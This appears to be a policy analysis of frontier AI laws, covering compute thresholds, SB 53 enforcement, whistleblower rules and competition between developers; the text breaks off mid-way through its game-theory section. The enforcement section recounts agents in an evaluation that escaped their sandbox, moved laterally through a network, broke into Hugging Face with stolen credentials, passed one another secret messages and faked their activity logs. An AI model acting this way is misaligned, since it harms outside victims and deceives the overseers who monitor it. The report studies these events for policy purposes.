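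The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the European Commission can also use other criteria. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a Californian working group's description of them. They include a model's parameter count, dataset size, cost, energy use, results on capability tests and market reach, for instance whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical thresholds miss. The Commission can therefore designate a model trained with less compute, provided that the model is general-purpose and someone recognizes that it is dangerous.

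| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Lower tier | Upper tier | Can a regulator add a smaller model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million for upper tier | Short transparency report, incident reports, honest statements, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, published risk assessments | No, only advise the legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million for upper tier | Short transparency report, incident reports, honest statements | As California, plus registration | No, only recommend changes |
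| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million for upper tier | As California | As California, plus registration and yearly audit | No, only recommend changes |
| EU AI Act | About 10²³ FLOP for lower tier, 10²⁵ for upper | None | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes |

### Three models and two developers

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token can be written as C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. About two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, compute the network's prediction, and the other four compute how to adjust the weights.

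Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all trillion parameters would give 9.3 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model just below the American threshold.

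The table shows the formula's results for this model and two larger ones, assuming each model is available in the EU and all three states, every law is fully in effect, and the EU has not designated any extra models.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Developer with $50 million in revenue | Developer with $5 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | EU lower tier | EU lower tier |
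| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | EU upper tier | EU upper tier |
| 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | EU upper tier, lower tier in all three states | EU upper tier, upper tier in all three states |

Revenue matters only for the largest model. The $5 billion company has no duties under any of the three state laws for the first two models, although it could easily afford to write a framework and hire an auditor. The second model would need about eight times as much compute for SB 53 to apply.

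A company with $50 million in revenue is unlikely to train the largest model, but it could. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same price per operation, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $100 million. A start-up could raise that from investors, and however much it raised, it would stay in the lower tier until its revenue passed $500 million.

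Small changes in compute near the threshold can also decide whether a law applies. If the developer of the largest model used 40 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion, pre-training would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the American threshold. The developer would then have to watch its post-training compute closely, because another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total to the threshold.

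### How many models exceed each line

Epoch AI's latest list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ends in mid-2025. It contains 33 models from twelve companies. Epoch AI believed another 22 models were below 10²⁵ but could not confidently rule them out. Only two of the 33 have a central estimate above 10²⁶. Grok-3 is well above it, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶, and the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. Eight of the other 31 have no numerical estimate.

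These counts are uncertain because many developers do not publish the figures that the formula needs. For some language models, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, using models with known compute as a guide. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5 were too low by that factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is above the American threshold. In its wider database, Epoch AI considers its "confident" figures accurate to within a factor of three and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of thirty. Outsiders can show that a model is far above or below a threshold, but for models near the threshold, a regulator has to rely on the developer's own records.

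No newer count exists for December 2026, only projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of about 10 and 80. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from July 2026, put the current number at "only a handful". If that is right, growth has probably been closer to the low scenario. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

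A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold. The number of dangerous models below the threshold can also grow each year, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

### How a model can become more capable without crossing a line

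*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, summarises four techniques other researchers have identified for staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model into a larger one, or use unusually large amounts of compute when running the model.

The first three let a developer benefit from training that somebody else has paid for. Cursor said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. If a company built on the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP model in the table in the same proportion, the finished product would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Even if a regulator counted the base model's compute as the company's own, the total would be only 12% of the threshold in the American laws.

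Distillation is another way to reuse an existing model. A developer has a strong "teacher" model produce answers, often with its reasoning, and trains a smaller "student" model on them. The student can learn some of the teacher's abilities without repeating the teacher's training. By the formula, training a student with 32 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of the teacher's output takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the American threshold. The state laws count the compute used to train a model and later change it, but do not expressly count the compute used to train a separate teacher. The EU's Act is somewhat stricter because its recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, though not the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

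Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation for each task. It can reason for longer before answering, or produce many answers and have a checking program pick the best. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the 32-billion-parameter model made 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, it would use about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly two millionths of its training compute. None of the four laws counts this computation towards its threshold.

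Ansari suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do something that would otherwise need 10²⁶, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers automatically, as it can in much of coding and mathematics, and less when checking requires a slow laboratory experiment.

Frontier companies use all these techniques too, so those that train the largest models will usually stay ahead, and a threshold can still identify the leading developers fairly well. It is much worse at identifying every developer whose model could cause serious harm, because harm depends on what a model can do, whether or not a rival has a better one. If a certain level of skill at cyberattacks is dangerous, it remains dangerous after frontier models have surpassed it and models with that skill have become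 cheap.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. According to Ansari, Sara Hooker argues that thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable. Others consider them practical if regulators also test capabilities and monitor models after release. Ansari similarly thinks thresholds are useful for a first screening but cannot regulate what happens after training.

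### SB 1047 and the objection about small models

California's legislators debated this weakness before they passed SB 53. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047. It covered models that used at least 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, a way to shut a model down completely, and an independent auditor. The bill would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models that could change by regulation which models the law covered.

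Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected partly because a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used it in a high-risk setting. Both objections arise because the bill used size as a substitute for danger, so it could miss dangerous small models and over-regulate low-risk uses of large ones.

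An example in the committee's analysis shows that a specialised model can have a dangerous ability without being a frontier model. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons, some of them new molecules. Proposing a molecule is far from making and using it, so the experiment does not show that the system alone could have caused a mass attack. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have covered the system.

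After the veto, Newsom appointed the working group whose report shaped SB 53. The group advised against relying on a single threshold and recommended that policymakers be able to change both the value of a threshold and what it measures. Early versions of SB 53 partly followed this advice. They let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. They also included some foundation models below the compute threshold, set the revenue test at $100 million and required audits from 2030.

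Legislators removed all of these provisions to address opponents' concerns. The final bill raised the revenue test to $500 million, excluded models below 10²⁶ FLOP and replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It had the same compute threshold as the bill he had vetoed and did no more about small, specialised models, but it required much less of the developers it covered, which probably mattered more to his decision. The law's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

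### The case for a high threshold

The main argument for leaving smaller developers out is the cost of compliance. SB 53's findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Much of the work of writing a framework, assessing risks and preparing for an audit is probably the same whatever a company earns, so these duties would be far heavier for a start-up with 20 employees than for Google. Strict rules could also discourage small companies from releasing models openly, and independent researchers depend on open models for much of their work.

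High thresholds also focus regulators' limited attention on the models most likely to cause severe harm. Models trained with more compute generally do better on tests, so a new dangerous ability will usually appear first in one of the largest models. A regulator with a small staff can learn more from examining ten such models than from collecting forms about thousands of others. Even a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have covered at least 324 models by May 2025, according to Epoch AI, and only 156 of those met its standard for a notable model.

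SB 53's supporters add that evidence from frontier companies can guide later rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains that legislators can entrench bad rules if they act too early and can leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 has the companies with the most expertise disclose what they know about the risks, so that governments can base later policies on it.

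This works only if the later policies arrive in time, and the yearly review may be too slow. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months. If a frontier company reported a dangerous new ability in the spring, the Department of Technology might not recommend a change until the following January, and the legislature would still have to pass a bill. By then, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability. The Attorney General's original power would have allowed faster changes, but it would have left developers less certain which rules applied to them.

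Compute also has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can work out before training begins whether a model will exceed the threshold, and a single number leaves less room for argument than a judgement about danger. A capability test can be run only once the model exists, and it can miss abilities that the testers did not know how to bring out. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well but the third only roughly, because Epoch AI's error margins are large.

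Cost is a strong reason to exempt developers of smaller models from frameworks and audits, but a weak reason to exempt them from lighter duties. California's short transparency report has seven items, which many developers already publish on the model's download page. A duty to report serious incidents costs a developer little unless one happens. Legislators could extend these two duties to models trained with well below 10²⁶ FLOP without imposing the rest. SB 53 currently only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and developers that have never trained a frontier model have no duty to report.

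### Regulating the company instead of the model

A legislature could avoid some of these problems by regulating companies based on their size or AI spending. A company above the cutoff would have to manage the risks of all its AI work, including models that it distils, modifies or runs with large amounts of computation. It could not avoid these duties by keeping each training run just under a threshold. In the worked example, the $5 billion developer would have duties for all three models.

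This approach also fits what the laws require. Protecting weights from theft, handling whistleblowers and managing the internal use of AI depend on how a company operates, and one set of procedures usually covers several models. SB 53 already places the duty to have a framework on the developer, and a single model above the threshold triggers that duty.

Choosing a measure of size is difficult. Revenue is easy to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it does not measure the ability to build dangerous models. A supermarket chain with a small AI team would exceed a $500 million revenue threshold, while a laboratory with billions from investors but no product would not. Spending on AI research or compute would identify serious developers better, but the state would have to define what counts as AI spending, and companies might classify their costs to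 stay below the limit.

A test based only on company size would also exclude a developer with $50 million in revenue and a model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the state laws now cover at least in their lower tier. California, New York and Illinois apply their stricter duties only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, which favours developers. A law that applied those duties to developers exceeding either threshold would cover rich companies with smaller models and well-funded start-ups with very large ones, but not a small team that used a drug-design model to make poisons.

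## What happens when a developer breaks a safety law?

A large frontier developer that breaks California's SB 53 can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but only if the state learns of the breach and the Attorney General sues. No developer is publicly known to have paid such a fine in the law's first eleven months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face's servers. State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California later sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

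### From incident to penalty under SB 53

Enforcement usually has to start with a report from the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state can be short, covering the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

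Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

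Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before anyone has been harmed. If someone stole a model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law gives it no power to fine anyone.

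Only the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for the law's civil penalties. The penalties apply if the developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own safety framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a framework that was 100 days late could be one violation or many. A developer accused of making a false statement has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

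Victims, competitors and advocacy groups cannot sue for these penalties. However, SB 53 states that its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit other legal remedies. This left California free to sue OpenAI on different grounds.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began with an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from launching cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages.

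The agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then moved from computer to computer through OpenAI's research network until they found one connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in, partly by using stolen credentials.

About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Some faked parts of their activity logs.

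The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

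### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Most of the law's definition of catastrophic risk clearly does not fit. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage near the $1 billion in the definition.

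The clause on deception is harder to rule out, because agents that fake their logs could be deceiving their developer to avoid monitoring. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, and KQED says this covers OpenAI's test, but OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. The state would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no method for judging that. The office's conclusion is reasonable, but a stricter regulator could probably have argued for a report.

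Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's audits might also have found weaknesses in the sandbox earlier. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed this flaw, since OpenAI's own staff had not.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company proposed that developers monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, because this definition does not require an injury or a billion dollars in damage.

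OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Its proposal came 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by agents, and only days before the legislative session ended. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

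California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. It had no equivalent public disclosure rule for a developer whose models did the hacking.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Other states had raised the possibility of legal action within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, several attorneys general wrote that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

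Bonta sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public-nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

The state argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, although it knew its safeguards were inadequate. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Its nuisance claim is that such experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

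These laws suit the case better than SB 53 in two ways. First, the state can argue that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public without showing that a critical safety incident occurred. Second, it can ask for court orders that change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty section allows only fines. California might also have used SB 53 to accuse OpenAI of not following its safety framework, since the state alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. But the state would have had to show that those policies were part of the framework, which deals only with catastrophic risks.

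California also alleges that the attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI acknowledged to the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. In its complaint, the state cites attacks on code databases and a foreign government's health database, and one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. The count does not show how serious most of the incidents were, and some may have been minor. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide the details needed to tell.

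The state wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public, return any money it obtained improperly and give up the resulting profits. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty incidents, counted once against each defendant, would come to $400,000. If the court found that each defendant had misled 100,000 customers and counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $500 million.

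OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office.

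Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar failures, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure. This is a good argument for regulating the whole industry, but it does not refute the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing, which the state still has to prove.

Four non-profits sued a wider group of companies that same month, seeking court orders. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. It cites incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. SB 53 would not have let the non-profits sue over a company's safety framework, but the older Unfair Competition Law lets private groups bring a case.

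### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had not followed its own framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the advocacy group behind the Watchtower tracker, argued that this category required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour such as deceiving users, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. It said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

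OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI had tested the model and concluded that it lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests.

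Calvin did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in public tests of autonomous work, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new one lacked the ability. The group argued that even if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

That last argument is the most persuasive. OpenAI could easily have amended its framework to make the condition explicit, and critics could then have debated whether it was a good rule. Instead, the company explained the rule in the safety report for the same model, in effect interpreting its own promise after it knew which interpretation it needed.

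The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty has become public since. To win in court, the state would probably have to show that the stricter reading was correct or, if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, that OpenAI's judgement about autonomy was wrong. Vague company frameworks make both harder to prove.

The Midas Project made another accusation in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. This kind of accusation is easier to check, because an outsider can see whether a document was published without judging what a model can do.

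### Federal investigations

The United States has no federal law equivalent to SB 53, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Reports of an expanding FTC investigation appeared at the end of September 2026, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In mid-October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

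Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can obtain an order that sets rules for the company and then seek penalties if the company breaks them. The FTC has national jurisdiction, which is its main advantage over California. Its main limitation is that it enforces consumer law, so it has a clearer case against a developer that made false promises than against one that took dangerous risks but promised nothing.

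### Fines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To do so, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, giving the Commission misleading information and refusing to let it evaluate a model. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

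These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. As far as is publicly known, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has not fined anyone in the four months since. That is too short a time to judge its enforcement, because the Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response before imposing a fine, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

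The Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine. Signing the Code may therefore reduce a fine, but it does not protect a company that breaks the Act.

### How much a fine costs a large company

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the size of a fine by the chance of having to pay it:

expected penalty = chance of penalty × fine

A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $38,000 a minute. Gallagher mentions reports that Anthropic was approaching this level of revenue in early 2026. If the company has a 50% chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, its expected penalty is $500,000, or about 13 minutes of revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million. At the same 50% chance, the expected penalty would be $300 million, or about five and a half days of revenue.

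| Penalty | Full amount | Expected cost at 50% | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $500,000 | 13 minutes |
| Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations by each of two defendants | $400,000 | $200,000 | 5 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $300 million | 5.5 days |

Whether the penalty deters a breach depends on what the company would gain. Suppose it could raise its yearly revenue by 0.1%, or $20 million, by releasing a model before finishing the tests in its framework. SB 53's fine for one violation would not make this unprofitable, even if the company were certain to pay it. Under the EU's rules, a chance of just over 3% of paying a $600 million fine would make it unprofitable, because 3.3% of $600 million is about $20 million. Better detection can therefore deter breaches much more effectively in Europe, but in California it does little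 to deter a company this size unless the state can count many violations.

A fixed cap is also harder on smaller companies. The same expected penalty of $500,000 equals about seven hours of revenue for a company that takes in $600 million a year, just above SB 53's threshold for large developers.

A company can have a strong interest in obeying SB 53 even though the fine is trivial, because the calculation leaves out other consequences that may matter more. If a court order delayed a product and reduced the company's $20 billion yearly revenue by 1%, the company would lose $200 million, 200 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. It might also have to give up profits, defend itself against private lawsuits and spend months answering subpoenas. Customers, investors and employees may leave a company they consider reckless.

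Lawsuits and bad press are less predictable than fines, and they do not always match the seriousness of the breach. A dramatic cyberattack attracts both, whereas few customers will notice that a company skipped an evaluation. Fines are therefore most useful for breaches that create risk without causing visible harm, but in these cases SB 53's cap on fines gives a rich company little reason to worry.

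### What regulators know depends on what companies disclose

A fine also requires someone to discover the breach. Under SB 53, the state learns about a model mostly from documents that the developer writes. Large developers must submit summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. They can black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

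The public sees even less of the incident reports, which the law exempts from public-records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the state can share them with legislators and the governor, but even those copies may omit information that companies call trade secrets. The first annual summary of incidents, with anonymised and combined data, is due on 1 January 2027. It may show how many incidents companies reported without revealing which companies reported them.

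At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state could not tell from the number of reports alone, because receiving none could mean either that there were no critical safety incidents or that companies had failed to recognise or report them.

The Hugging Face case shows how much the discovery of a breakout can depend on an outside victim. OpenAI says it only learned that it had lost control of the agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A breakout that harmed nobody else, or that the victim failed to detect, might have stayed secret. The state learned of the 80 incidents because it could question OpenAI during an investigation, which it opened only after an attack had become public.

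Independent researchers also depended on the company's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked. They gave the public a detailed account of what the agents did, but could not establish whether managers had ignored warnings.

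Penalties for silence have to be large if disclosure is expensive. Suppose that disclosing an incident will cost a company an amount C in lawsuits and lost customers. If it hides the incident, outsiders have a chance q of discovering it, in which case the company pays C and an additional fine F. On cost alone, the company will disclose only if hiding is at least as expensive:

q × (C + F) ≥ C, which means F ≥ C × (1 − q) / q

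If disclosing an incident would cost a company $25 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the fine has to be at least $100 million to deter concealment. SB 53's $1 million fine would be enough only if disclosure cost no more than $250,000. This helps explain why the law keeps incident reports confidential. Confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting, which makes a small fine more effective, but it also prevents customers and researchers from learning about the incident. These figures hold only if the state fines every company it catches, so real fines would have to be larger.

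The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 report on implementing SB 53 describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Because SB 53 requires neither government testing nor independent audits, the state must for now rely heavily on trust in companies.

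### How far whistleblower rules help

Employees can reveal problems that a company leaves out of its official documents. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Unlike most incident-reporting rules, this protection can apply before any harm occurs. A member of OpenAI's safety staff who believed a weak sandbox could lead to a catastrophic cyberattack could have warned the Attorney General in advance.

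The law gives these employees fairly strong support in court. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same step anyway. The court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees and can grant temporary protection during the case. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through their anonymous internal channel.

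However, the whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintained the package service that the agents exploited might not qualify, although they could have been the first to notice the flaw.

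California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report something they reasonably believe is illegal. This is less useful for AI safety, because a developer can do something dangerous without breaking any law. An engineer outside the safety team who warned about a risky but legal experiment could have much weaker protection than a colleague whose job included managing that risk.

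SB 53 also protects disclosures only if they are made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, one of the employee's managers, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or independent researchers. An employee who thinks the authorities have ignored a warning may therefore have to stay silent or risk a dispute over whether the law applies.

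## Does competition reward developers for imposing fewer restrictions?

Pressure from rivals can affect a developer more than a fine. If one company spends months on tests and safeguards while another releases a similar model immediately, the first may lose customers, investors and staff. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because its rivals were not slowing down. xAI has marketed Grok as a chatbot that will do what others refuse to do. But customers, courts and employees can also punish carelessness. In September 2026, leaders of four of the largest American developers said they wanted to slow down together.

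### Two developers, careful or careless

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models. Each can be careful, by finishing its tests and adding safeguards, or careless, by releasing early with fewer restrictions. In the table, the first number in each cell is how well A does and the second is how well B does.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
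| A is careless | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being careless. A therefore does better by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is malicious or misjudges the risk. The table doesn't include any harm to the public.

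A penalty can reverse the result. If a careless developer faces an expected penalty of p, it earns 4 − p against a careful rival and 2 − p against a careless one. Once p is more than 1, being careful earns more in both cases. A regulator that punishes one breach in four would therefore need a fine of more than 4.

Now suppose the law covers only A. A will be careful and get 1, while B will be careless and get 4. Without the law each would have got 2, so the law has halved A's payoff and doubled B's. A then has good reason to fight the law, move somewhere it doesn't apply, or demand that it also cover B.

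### When trust is enough

The result depends heavily on how much a lone careless developer gains. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers reduce its payoff from 4 to 2.5, and the other numbers stay the same. A now does best by being careful if B is careful, because 3 is more than 2.5, but still does best by being careless if B is careless. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

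A's choice then depends on trust. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will be careful:

careful: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

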